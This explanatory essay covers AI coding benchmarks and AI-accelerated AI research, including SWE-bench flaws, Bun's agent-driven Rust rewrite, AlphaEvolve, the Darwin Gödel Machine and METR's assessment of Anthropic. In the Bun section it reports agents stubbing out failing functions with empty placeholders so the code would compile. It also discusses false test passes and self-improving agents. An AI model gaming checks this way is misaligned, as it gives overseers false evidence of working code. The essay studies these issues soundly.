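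Some successes came from memory. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The tests for one of them required a setting called "edit_only", which the task description did not explicitly ask for. The model's written reasoning shows that it had memorized the name from a later version of the software. All the leading models that OpenAI tested could reproduce some of the original fixes or details of the problem descriptions.

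OpenAI therefore recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious. AI agents then examined the flagged tasks, with a researcher making the final decision, and 200 were judged broken (27 percent of the 731). Five software engineers separately reviewed each of the 286 and judged 249 broken (34 percent). Another audit, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, found that 15 to 24 percent of the tasks were unsolvable.

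The best score on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. The top model passed about 587 tasks, but by OpenAI's two counts, only 482 or 531 tasks were sound. Even by the higher count, the model must have passed at least 56 broken ones. Many of these may have had tests that check too little, which the engineers named as the main problem in 9.4 percent of all tasks. The model may have passed others by guessing correctly, remembering the answer or looking it up.

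### Whether maintainers would accept the code

Tests also don't measure whether code is clear and fits the rest of the project. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers of three well-known Python projects reviewed 296 changes that five AI models wrote to address 95 issues from SWE-bench Verified. ("PR" stands for *pull request*, a proposed change to a project's code, and "main" is the official version.) They also reviewed 47 changes that people had written and the projects had accepted years before. The maintainers did not know which changes came from people.

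The reviewers accepted only 68 percent of the changes written by humans, so their decisions partly depended on taste or chance. METR adjusted for this by dividing each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a rate of 34 percent becomes 50 percent. The adjusted rates were still, on average, 24 percentage points lower than the models' test scores. About half of the changes that passed the tests would not have been accepted. Some were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke code elsewhere in the program or did not solve the problem, so they were false passes in the strict sense.

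The effect on time horizons was larger still. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of about 50 minutes based on test results, but only about 8 minutes based on the maintainers' judgments. METR considers these estimates uncertain because most of the tasks are of similar length, but it is confident that the tests greatly overstate the horizon.

The models had only one attempt at each task, whereas programmers usually revise their work after a reviewer comments on it. METR thinks better instructions might solve many of the problems. The most recent model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, dates from September 2025, so the gap may be smaller for current models. METR found weak evidence that acceptance by maintainers was improving more slowly than test scores, but the difference was no longer statistically significant when METR included only models that were the best when they were released.

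### Half a million lines in eleven days

AI agents can still do a great deal with a thorough test suite. Bun is a widely used program for running JavaScript outside a web browser. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wrote it in Zig, a language where programmers must manage memory themselves, and memory-management mistakes kept causing crashes and leaks. In May 2026, he had AI agents translate all 535,496 lines into Rust, whose compiler catches many of these mistakes. The work took 11 days, with up to 64 copies of an unreleased Claude model running at once.

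In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year for the rewrite. At Anthropic's list prices, the computing would have cost about $165,000. Sumner works for Anthropic, which makes Claude and bought Bun in December 2025, so he has an interest in presenting the result favourably. But the Rust version is in use. Willison (2026) found the names of 563 Rust files inside his copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and Bun (2026) announced the official release on 20 August.

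Bun's existing tests made the rewrite possible. They are written in TypeScript, a language Bun runs, so the same tests worked for the Zig and Rust versions. On one Linux system, there are about 60,000 tests with nearly 1.4 million individual checks. When the agents' code first ran on the project's test servers, 972 test files failed, and two days later only 23 did. Sumner merged the code once every test passed on all six supported platforms. He says he confirmed the tests were really running, and that nobody had skipped or deleted any.

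Earlier, when Sumner asked the agents to get the code to compile, they replaced functions that caused errors with empty placeholders, the kind of shortcut that leads to false passes. He noticed and changed the instructions. Throughout the project, at least two other copies of Claude also reviewed each change and looked for reasons it was wrong.

By July, users and developers had found 19 bugs that the rewrite had introduced, all of which the team has fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently. In Zig, for example, a certain kind of check always runs the code inside it. The Rust equivalent runs that code only in the version developers use for debugging, so the released version lost a step that Bun needed for reloading web pages. In another case, an agent had put in a provisional number and nobody had replaced it. This cut the number of long file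 names Bun could handle from 8.4 million to about 270,000, a limit that some real projects exceeded.

*Bun’s Rust rewrite hardens runtime, HTTP, and installs* (2026), an independent summary of changes to Bun's code, lists 36 security problems fixed in the week of the merge. *GC fixes, resolver hardening, and CI guardrails* (2026), from the same site, describes further memory-error fixes from three weeks later. It is unclear how many of these problems the rewrite introduced and how many were already in the Zig version.

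The rewrite also did what Sumner wanted. It fixed 128 bugs left in the last Zig release. In a test that built the same project 2,000 times, the Rust version's memory use levelled off at about 600 megabytes, while the Zig version's reached 6,745. The software company Prisma found that the Rust version worked better for its service than the stable release, but cautioned that people still had to review the translated code and rework parts of it in small pieces.

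### Which parts of the work have a score

A translated program is unusually easy to check, because the original shows what it should do. If the tests don't cover some case, a programmer can run both versions and compare the results. Speeding up a program and fixing a known bug are also easy to score. A programmer can time the program before and after a change, and can usually turn a known bug into a test that fails until the bug is fixed. In all three kinds of work, agents can try many times and find out each time how well they did.

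There is no such score for deciding what to build. Tests can check only whether a new feature does what somebody decided it should do. Developers find out whether people want it after its release, if at all. Ease of maintenance is also hard to score, because it depends on how long later changes take, and those changes are often made months afterwards by other programmers. Sumner made these decisions for Bun. He judged that memory errors justified a rewrite, chose Rust, and asked for a close translation so that his team would still recognise the code.

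### More code and its effects

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines what happened when a whole business software company used such tools. In June 2025, the company's technology chief set a target of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

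He and his colleagues compared each developer's output before and after the developer started using AI, then adjusted for the change over the same months among coworkers whose AI use had not changed. For example, if a developer's output rises by 50 percent while those coworkers' output rises by 20 percent, the estimated effect of AI is a gain of 25 percent (1.5 / 1.2 = 1.25).

The table shows how work at the company changed.

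| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Lines changed in the median pull request | 35 | 61 |
| Pull requests that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests that an AI tool reviewed | 19% | 84% |

Output per developer slightly more than doubled, and by the main estimate, AI raised it by 46 percent. The gain was about 12 percent when developers started using AI, and it grew as they used it longer. The size of the effect is uncertain because developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it. Two other statistical methods give average gains of only 14 and 18 percent, neither significant at the 5 percent level. He and colleagues think these methods underestimate an effect that grows over time.

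A target like this encourages developers to split their work into smaller pull requests, a human version of reward hacking. But the pull requests got larger, and the number that added features or fixed bugs grew faster than the total. The count still doesn't measure what the extra code is worth.

Most of the burden fell on reviewers. Pull requests tripled, while the number of reviewers grew by only 50%. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, which is evidence against a sudden drop in quality. But that measure would not reveal hidden defects or code that is hard to maintain.

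Human review also becomes less common elsewhere as automation increases. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examines public code from 224 organisations that develop AI. People reviewed about 80 percent of the pull requests that showed no signs of AI use. For those that did show signs, the share was typically about 8 percentage points lower. The difference disappears when the results are weighted by contributor, so a few very productive people may account for it.

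The gains at He and colleagues' company came mostly in newer repositories, where output rose by 44 percent after developers adopted AI. In repositories from before 2022, it rose by 12 percent, which could be due to chance. This may help explain the result of an older METR experiment, described in Second Thoughts' *Not So Fast*, in which 16 experienced developers worked on 246 tasks in mature projects. They were allowed to use AI on a randomly chosen set of the tasks. With the tools of early 2025, they took 19 percent longer when they could use AI, although they believed it had made them 20 percent faster. Today's tools are much stronger, but the experiment is still a reason not to rely on developers' own impressions.

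In a September 2026 study of AI coding tools, Demirer, Musolff and Yang found much more coding activity, a smaller increase in software releases and no matching rise in downloads. Downloads are an imperfect measure of value, since a program may improve for its existing users without attracting new ones. Still, the gains were largest in coding, which AI tools speed up directly, and smallest in downloads, the measure closest to users.

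Extra code can be worth a lot even if its value does not grow in proportion to its volume. Anthropic reports that its contributors merge eight times as much code per day as before AI. In METR's *Notes*, Thomas Kwa argues that, under standard economic assumptions, this implies coding agents alone have more than doubled what individual researchers there can get done.

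## Programs that search for better programs

Stockfish's volunteers propose changes, and Fishtest plays matches to determine which ones to keep. Several research groups have used a similar method, with a language model proposing the changes instead of volunteers and an automatic test evaluating them. Jost Triller had little success with this method on Stockfish, but it has worked much better in mathematics and in Google's computing systems, where measuring a small gain doesn't take hundreds of thousands of games.

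### One round of the search

The systems differ in their details, but a typical round has five steps:

1. The system keeps an archive of programs with their scores. At first it holds a single program that a person wrote, which can be very crude.
2. It picks a *parent* from the archive, usually one with a high score.
3. A language model reads the parent and its results, often along with other programs from the archive, and writes a change to the code.
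4. The system runs the changed program, and an *evaluator*, a piece of code that people supply, scores the result.
5. If the new program works, it joins the archive, and the next round begins.

Older evolutionary methods changed programs at random or by rules that people had to write for each kind of problem. A language model is trained on a great deal of human-written code, so more of its changes make sense.

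The archive is the main difference from Stockfish's procedure, which keeps a change only if it helps almost at once. An archive keeps programs with mediocre scores in case a later change makes one of them better than all the others.

### AlphaEvolve

Google DeepMind's FunSearch used this kind of loop in 2023 to improve single functions of 10 to 20 lines. According to Google DeepMind (2025), this was the first time language models had helped discover something new and provably correct about an open scientific problem. Its successor, AlphaEvolve, can change hundreds of lines of code and needs thousands of attempts where FunSearch needed millions. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) also report in *AlphaEvolve* that the system finds better programs with a stronger language model, whereas FunSearch gained nothing from larger models.

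AlphaEvolve's best-known result concerns multiplying matrices, which are tables of numbers. The schoolbook method for two 4 × 4 matrices takes 64 multiplications of single numbers. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2 × 2 matrices with 7 multiplications instead of 8. Using his method on 4 × 4 matrices divided into four blocks, and again to multiply the blocks, takes 7 × 7 = 49. AlphaEvolve found a procedure that takes 48 and works for complex numbers. Procedures with fewer than 49 already existed, but they don't work on blocks, so they didn't help with larger matrices. For 1,024 × 1,024 matrices, using the new procedure on five levels of nested blocks takes 48⁵ multiplications instead of 49⁵, about 10 percent fewer.

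AlphaEvolve found this procedure by improving a program that searches for such procedures. It started with a standard search program and made 15 successive changes to it. In total, it beat the best known results for 14 matrix sizes.

Novikov and colleagues also tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open problems in mathematics. It matched the best known result in about 75 percent of cases and beat it in about 20 percent. Some of the improvements are tiny. In 11 dimensions, it arranged 593 non-overlapping spheres so that all touch a central sphere of the same size, compared with 592 before. In a problem posed by Paul Erdős, it lowered an upper bound from 0.380926 to 0.380924. Javier Gómez-Serrano and Terence Tao, both outside mathematicians, suggested most of the problems on which it made discoveries and advised on how to formulate them.

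The table shows what AlphaEvolve did for Google's own systems.

| Part of Google's systems | Result | How Google checked it |
|---|---|---|
| Assigning jobs to machines in data centres | Recovers 0.7 percent of Google's computing capacity | Simulation on new data, then measurements in use |
| Matrix multiplication for training Gemini | 23 percent faster, which cuts total training time by 1 percent | Timing on real chips, with half of the cases held back for the final test |
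| An arithmetic circuit in a future TPU chip | Fewer unnecessary bits | Review by the chip's designers |
| FlashAttention, a core calculation in language models | 32 percent faster | Random inputs, then experts' confirmation for all possible inputs |

The improvement in data centres comes from a remarkably short formula. For each job and each machine with enough room, let c be the share of the machine's free processing capacity that the job would use, and m the share of its free memory. The job goes to the machine with the highest

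−(c + m + m/c + c/m)

as long as no other considerations intervene. If a job would take 20 percent of both on one machine, the score is −2.4. If it would take 50 percent of the processing capacity and 10 percent of the memory on another, the score is −5.8. The formula therefore avoids using up one resource while leaving a lot of the other, which no further job could then use. Google preferred it to a neural network trained by reinforcement learning partly because engineers can read it.

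Anyone can check the mathematical results by calculation, because Google published them. Google measured the engineering gains on its own systems, and outsiders can't repeat those measurements. The chip design gain was also less useful than it sounds, since other design tools found the same simplification later in the process. Some outside evidence supports the method itself. *CodeEvolve* (2025) describes an open-source system that matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on 5 of 9 benchmarks. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) reports that researchers have also used AlphaEvolve to prove new limits on how closely fast programs can approximate the best solution to certain problems, including a version of the travelling salesman problem.

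People still have to write the evaluator, which can be the hardest part. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) found that experts using AlphaEvolve spent many months discovering which constraints and rewards would lead it to valid solutions.

### An agent that edits its own code

AlphaEvolve improves other programs, while the Darwin Gödel Machine applies the same loop to the program that writes the changes. It is named after the *Gödel machine*, a hypothetical program that the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed, which would rewrite its own code whenever it could prove that the change was an improvement. Such proofs are practically impossible for real software, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaced the proof with a test.

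The system starts with a simple coding agent, a Python program that lets a language model work on a repository. The model is Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Its weights stay fixed while the code around it changes, including the agent's instructions, tools and order of steps. In each round, OpenAI's o1 model reads the record of a task the agent failed and proposes one improvement, which the agent then makes to its own code. The new agent joins the archive only if it can still edit code.

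The system chooses parents at random, with a probability proportional to

1 / (1 + e^(−10(a − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + n)

where a is the share of tasks the agent solves and n is the number of its working offspring. An agent that solves 50 percent of tasks and has four working offspring gets 0.5 × 0.2, or 0.10. One that solves only 40 percent but has no offspring gets 0.27, so the system picks it almost three times as often. As in AlphaZero's search, the second factor directs attention to options that the system has hardly explored.

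After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50 percent of 200 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, compared with 20 percent for the original. The run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000. The agent had acquired a tool for editing parts of a file instead of overwriting all of it. It also made several attempts at a task and had a model choose the best one, so part of the gain came from using more computing per task. An open-source agent that people had designed around the same language model solved 51 percent of the same tasks, so the system had roughly matched human designers.

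Zhang and colleagues repeated the experiment on Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages, using OpenAI's o3-mini to solve the tasks. They also removed parts of the method to see how much each contributed. The table shows the percentage of tasks that the best agent solved. The Polyglot percentages are based on only 50 tasks.

| Version | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
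| Original agent | 20.0 | 14.0 |
| Full method | 50.0 | 38.0 |
| The original agent writes every change | 39.0 | 28.0 |
| The parent is always the best agent so far | 39.7 | 30.0 |
| No archive, only the latest working agent | 23.0 | 14.0 |

Without an archive, there was almost no progress, because one bad change could spoil all later ones. Always choosing the best agent also did clearly worse than the full method.

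The scores are probably somewhat too high, because a system that picks the best of many agents by their scores on a few tasks is partly selecting for luck. The winning agent solved 38 percent of the smaller set of Polyglot tasks but 30.7 percent of the full benchmark, while the original agent's score hardly changed.

Tests of whether the improvements transfer to other models gave mixed results. The agent developed on SWE-bench with Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised o3-mini's score on that benchmark from 23.0 to 33.0 percent and the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet's from 19.0 to 59.5 percent. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had done no better than its predecessor with the original tools, so those tools had apparently been limiting its performance. The agent developed on Polyglot helped other models much less, raising Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score there from 32.0 to 33.3 percent and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's from 35.6 to 36.8 percent.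 Zhang and colleagues also count these results as evidence that the improvements generalise, but gains of little more than one point are weak support.

### Later systems

The Darwin Gödel Machine is built on the assumption that an agent that is good at coding tasks is also good at improving itself. This assumption can be wrong, for example if an agent solves many tasks with code too tangled to extend easily. The Huxley-Gödel Machine (2025) addresses this with *clade-level metaproductivity*, a measure described in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026). It guides the search by how productive a whole clade is, meaning an ancestor and all its descendants. An agent that solves 35 percent of tasks but whose descendants solve 50 percent can then be a better parent than one that solves 45 percent but has only weak descendants.

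In the Darwin Gödel Machine, people wrote the rules for choosing parents and maintaining the archive, and the agent cannot change them. Hyperagents, a 2026 system, also makes the procedure for modifying agents editable, and *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) credits it with gains in more than one field. The Chinese company MiniMax had its M2.7 model revise the code around a programming agent for 100 rounds without human help. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) reports a 30 percent improvement on the company's own tests.

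Other systems change how a model is trained, so its weights change too. *EvoTrainer* (2026) describes one that revises both the training and the tools for diagnosing problems with it. On software tasks, it beat a human-designed training procedure by 4.39 percentage points.

*A-Evolve-Training* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account of such a system and describes the experiment that Peter Bentley was commenting on. Shi and colleagues, at Amazon, entered a competition in which everyone tried to improve the same 30-billion-weight Nvidia model at logic puzzles. In each of four rounds, eight AI agents ran the training and reported the results. Seven changed the training data and settings, while the eighth repeated the unchanged baseline to measure the noise. A separate agent then wrote the research plan for the next round. The table shows the best scores.

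| Round | Internal test | Competition leaderboard |
|---|---|---|
| Human-written baseline | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 0.89 | 0.86 |

The best human entry scored 0.87, and the system ranked eighth among roughly 4,000 entries. In the third round, the agents raised the internal score sharply, mostly by improving on one type of puzzle, but the leaderboard score barely moved. The planning agent concluded that the internal test had become misleading. It then asked for changes that might raise the leaderboard score while lowering the internal one, and the leaderboard score rose.

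Shi and colleagues consider this a discovery, because the system changed what it counted as evidence. However, people had already given the planning agent fixed rules that required it to trust the leaderboard over the internal test and to watch the gap between them. The system also used leaderboard scores to decide what to try next, so the final 0.86 may partly reflect a good fit to those particular puzzles, and nobody has repeated the experiment.

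### Whether the gains compound

Gains can build on each other and still level off. Suppose the first round brings a gain g, and each later round brings r times the gain of the round before. If r is below 1, the total approaches

g / (1 − r)

If r is one half, the total gain never exceeds twice the first gain, however many rounds are run. The total grows without limit only if r is at least 1, and each round gains more than the last only if r is above 1.

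The Darwin Gödel Machine provides some evidence that better agents are also better at making improvements. The score on SWE-bench Verified rose by 30 points when improved agents wrote the changes, compared with 19 points when the original agent wrote every change and the gains soon tapered off. Nearly two thirds of the gain therefore needed no self-improvement, and the remaining 11 points might come from compounding. About 51 percent of the new agents could still edit code when improved agents wrote the changes, compared with 32.5 percent when the original agent did. The run with improved agents cost more than twice as much as the other, which cost about $10,000, so it gained less per dollar. Zhang and colleagues leave open whether a longer run would continue to improve, and they expect the fixed language model to limit how far such an agent can get.

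In A-Evolve-Training, the leaderboard score rose by 2 points out of 100 in each of the first two rounds and by 1 point in each of the last two. These gains show no sign of acceleration, though four rounded scores can't establish a trend and gains usually get harder near the top of a scale. The system also had little opportunity to accelerate. Every round started from the same human-written baseline, and only the research plan and a record of findings carried over. An earlier version, in which specialised agents built on each other's unfinished work, had failed because uncontrolled variations accumulated along with the improvements. The trained model never joined the agents doing the research, so its gains did not improve their work.

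All these systems also work towards a score that people chose. Chen and colleagues call this *bounded self-refinement* and distinguish it from open-ended improvement, in which a system also changes its own standard of success. They found that nearly all the papers they surveyed study the bounded kind, and that systems improve themselves more convincingly when their verifier is more reliable.

AlphaEvolve comes closer to a closed loop because it speeds up the training of Gemini, the model that writes its code changes, and a stronger Gemini helps it find more. But a 1 percent cut in training time is a small, one-time gain. To keep up the pace, the next version would have to save another 1 percent by changing code that AlphaEvolve has already improved. Such savings could still matter if AI systems found them in every part of AI research at once.

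## AI systems helping to build their successors

AlphaEvolve made one part of Gemini's training slightly faster. AI companies also use their models more widely in research, to write code for experiments, run the experiments and help interpret the results. If this speeds up the research, the companies get a better model sooner and can use it to speed up work on its successor.

This loop is much looser than self-play. People decide what the next model should be good at and which ideas deserve a large training run. Trials are also slow and expensive. AlphaZero finished more than a thousand chess games per second, whereas Anthropic completed training runs for three unreleased models between July and October 2026, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Researchers can test ideas on small models first, but an idea that helps a small model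 may not help a large one. They also have no measure of a better model as clear as a win in chess, so they rely largely on benchmark scores, which can rise more than a model's usefulness does.

The loop goes further than AlphaZero's in one respect, because the training procedure is one of the main things researchers and their AI assistants are trying to improve.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

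The most detailed public evidence about such a loop comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). From 12 August to 29 October, METR examined how fast Anthropic was improving its models and how much of that speed came from AI. Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, data on computing power and staff, and internal surveys. METR interviewed about 15 employees, according to the newsletter thezvi, which quotes long passages of the report.

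METR measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into a single number. Since October 2025, this number has grown 1.9 times as fast as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Overall, METR judges that Anthropic now improves its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks, but it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

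The result depends on which models go into the calculation and how one interprets their scores.

| Calculation | Speed-up since October 2025 |
|---|---|
| METR's main estimate | 1.9 |
| Anthropic's earlier estimate, without the newest internal models | 1.7 |
| With other companies' models included | 1.4 |
| With an allowance for one unusually large training run | 1.4 |
| Range across METR's ways of analysing the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 |

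Anthropic had published the figure of 1.7 with its model Haiku 5.5. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic has not released.

Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, lists as one of the assessment's main limitations that the figure is lower when other companies' models are included. METR suggests this may be because Anthropic was catching up with its rivals, or because its models were less tuned to the tests than theirs. If Anthropic was catching up, some of the speed-up may be temporary, because a company can follow methods that have worked elsewhere only until it draws level.

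The philosopher Toby Ord allowed for the fact that Anthropic's Claude Mythos came from a much bigger training run than earlier models. Such a run usually brings a one-off jump in ability. Ord argues that without that jump, the scores show progress only about 1.4 times as fast as before. Todd had reached a similar view in spring 2026 in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* He thought it more likely that a model about five times as large had brought later progress forward than that a feedback loop had begun.

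Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (recursive self-improvement) reports a reply to Ord from the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris. Shlegeris points out that the benchmark scores are only the public part of METR's analysis, not the main reason for its conclusion. The economist Karthik Tadepalli used public data to examine the comparison with other companies' models, expecting to cast doubt on METR's result, but came away convinced.

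Acceleration alone would not show that AI is improving AI. In April 2026, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which people had developed. But METR's comparison period, which runs to October 2025, already includes the first reasoning models, so their arrival cannot easily explain a further doubling after that date.

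METR also warns that Anthropic's progress may have been unusually slow before October 2025, which would make the recent rate look more impressive than it is. The index may also overstate progress because it consists mainly of tasks whose answers are easy to check. But it can miss progress as well. Rodriguez notes that the index's mathematics scores have hardly accelerated, even though AI systems have started to solve famous open problems.

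### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR is confident that the computing power used in Anthropic's training runs did not start growing faster, which rules out the simplest alternative explanation for the speed-up. It tentatively estimates that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current speed-up. If progress is now twice as fast as before, it would be about 1.2 times as fast without AI's help.

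Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind the 80 percent figure. The public part includes interviews in which employees credit AI with large gains in their own fields. One researcher told METR that the company had found very promising directions only because people could give Claude ten ideas at once and see which ones worked. The speed-up also seems to have begun around the time Claude became able to write code for hours without help, but this is weak evidence because METR thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025. METR relies more on the fact that the faster pace has lasted. New staff, new data or a research breakthrough may have started it, but according to Rodriguez they do not explain why it continued.

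Anthropic employees estimated in informal polls on the company's internal Slack that its best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. A few months earlier, they had given about half that figure for Claude Mythos 5. Infobae reports that METR considered these answers very weak evidence. Employees gave them with little thought, and a company does not speed up as much as its individual employees do, since they still have to wait for experiments and for one another. In May, METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic survey, partly for its small sample and the framing of its questions.

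Experiments would be more reliable than polls, but they are becoming harder to run. After the experiment in which experienced developers were slower with AI, METR began a larger one with newer tools. In February, METR (2026) called the new data unreliable because many developers had refused to take part if they had to do some of their work without AI. The developers who gain most from AI are probably the least willing to give it up, so the experiment would have underestimated the benefit.

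The amount of code is no better as a measure. Anthropic says the eightfold increase in merged code almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026) estimates that researchers' output has more than doubled, but notes that others at METR disagree.

### Redactions and METR's independence

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to redact anything not public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR acknowledges that readers now have to rely on its judgement much more than they should for a question this important. Even with the full evidence, METR's team disagreed about how to interpret the data.

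Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions. In a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to speed up too, which would increase the risks that worry METR. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research.

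Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic who complained that the report "is missing too much", and describes doubts about whether METR can act as a check on a company whose cooperation it needs. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, but AI companies give it free access to their models. Anthropic was also about to sell shares to the public, and investors may like to hear that its research is speeding up. None of this shows that METR's conclusion is wrong, but nobody outside the two organisations can check the strongest evidence for it.

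### Anthropic's threshold for faster research

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for this kind of acceleration. The company reaches that threshold if it observes or expects one year to bring as much progress as two years at the fastest pace it sustained without much help from AI, and if automation plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the increase.

In August 2026, Anthropic reported that progress had sped up by less than a factor of 2. METR partly disagreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), judging it plausible that the company had already crossed that threshold by 15 July. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the unredacted version, and the difference between 1.97 and 2 is tiny compared with the uncertainty in all these estimates. Most of the researchers involved, at both METR and Anthropic, still leaned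 towards thinking that the company had not yet crossed the threshold.

On 10 November, Anthropic changed its position and stated in a document for its stock market listing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on observations of current ones. A day earlier, it had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold by itself, though it was uncertain about this. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that the two statements are compatible, but that readers have too little of the forecasting evidence to assess the decision. McCandlish had promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis within weeks.

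Forecasts are useful because a benchmark score reflects research done months earlier, so a company that waits for the scores may react too late. Anthropic has admitted that in the past it noticed a significant acceleration only after it had happened.

### How much research AI does by itself

So far, AI mostly assists Anthropic's researchers. METR found no highly significant contribution by AI working fully autonomously on the most important stages of model training, although there were signs that autonomous work would soon matter more.

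Anthropic says that Claude "led" 26 percent of the company's AI research work in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. People still supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate how much of it Claude had led. The figure is compatible with METR's finding, because Claude's share could consist of many routine tasks and few important ones. If the ratings are roughly right, though, the division of labour is changing quickly.

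OpenAI announced in September that it had built an "automated research intern". In *Research acceleration* (2026), the company defines this as a system that carries out, under human direction, well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the research priorities. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that people had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks that took the system between four and eight hours. OpenAI aims to have an AI researcher, rather than an intern, by March 2028.

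These figures come from the companies that sell the models. In a small independent test, Kirgis and colleagues (*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, 2026) gave AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions of two unpublished papers and asked the papers' authors to judge the results. The agents did all of the engineering, but the authors rejected both results. Two papers are too few to estimate a success rate, but the outcome fits what METR heard at Anthropic, where AI speeds up the work and people still decide what is worth doing and whether the result is good.

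### How much faster the researchers would have to be

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more than a factor of 2. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains why with a rough calculation. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.

Models improve partly because companies train them with more computing power and partly because researchers find better methods. Suppose both used to contribute equally, at a rate of 1 each, and computing power continues to grow at its old rate. To double the total from 2 to 4, the contribution from better methods has to triple, from 1 to 3. Cotra thinks the real factor is probably between 2.5 and 3, but uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the size of the speed-up and AI's share in it.

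Finding better methods takes researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. In a simple model in which both matter equally,

speed of discovery = √(labour × computing power for experiments)

With the same computing power, researchers therefore need four times as much labour to make discoveries twice as fast, and nine times as much to make them three times as fast. Because faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, Cotra puts the current requirement at perhaps ten times as much labour. She means the equivalent of each researcher thinking, reading and typing ten times as fast, not ten times as many employees, who would get in each other's way.

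The calculated tenfold speedup is close to the 12 in the Slack polls, and Cotra finds the agreement surprisingly good. But the agreement is weak confirmation, because METR considers the polls almost worthless as evidence and the calculation rests on several rough assumptions. If it is implausible that AI makes researchers ten times as fast, then either AI's contribution is smaller than METR estimates or one of the assumptions is wrong.

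### When the loop speeds up by itself

AI can double the speed of research without starting an acceleration that sustains itself. Whether it does depends on how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Let *r* be the number of times AI efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort, meaning all the research anyone has done so far. Efficiency here is how much a system can do with a given amount of computing power. (This r has nothing to do with the ratio of successive gains in the section on program search.)

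To double efficiency once, researchers have to increase the cumulative effort by a factor of 2^(1/r). Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before. Now suppose that AI does all the research, and that research speed rises in step with efficiency. After each doubling, the research goes twice as fast, so the next doubling takes

2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the last. With r at 1.2, this factor is about 0.89, and each doubling takes 11 percent less time than the last. With r at 0.7, it is about 1.35, and each takes 35 percent longer. The table shows how many months a doubling takes if the first one takes six.

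| Doubling | r = 1.2 | r = 1 | r = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 2nd | 5.3 | 6 | 8.1 |
| 5th | 3.8 | 6 | 20 |
| 10th | 2.1 | 6 | 87 |

The loop speeds up by itself only if r is above 1. Below 1, AI systems still improve themselves, but more and more slowly. The first ten doublings take a little over three years at r = 1.2, while the tenth alone takes more than seven years at r = 0.7. No real process could speed up forever, and r may fall as researchers use up the best ideas, much as extra speed helps a chess engine less and less.

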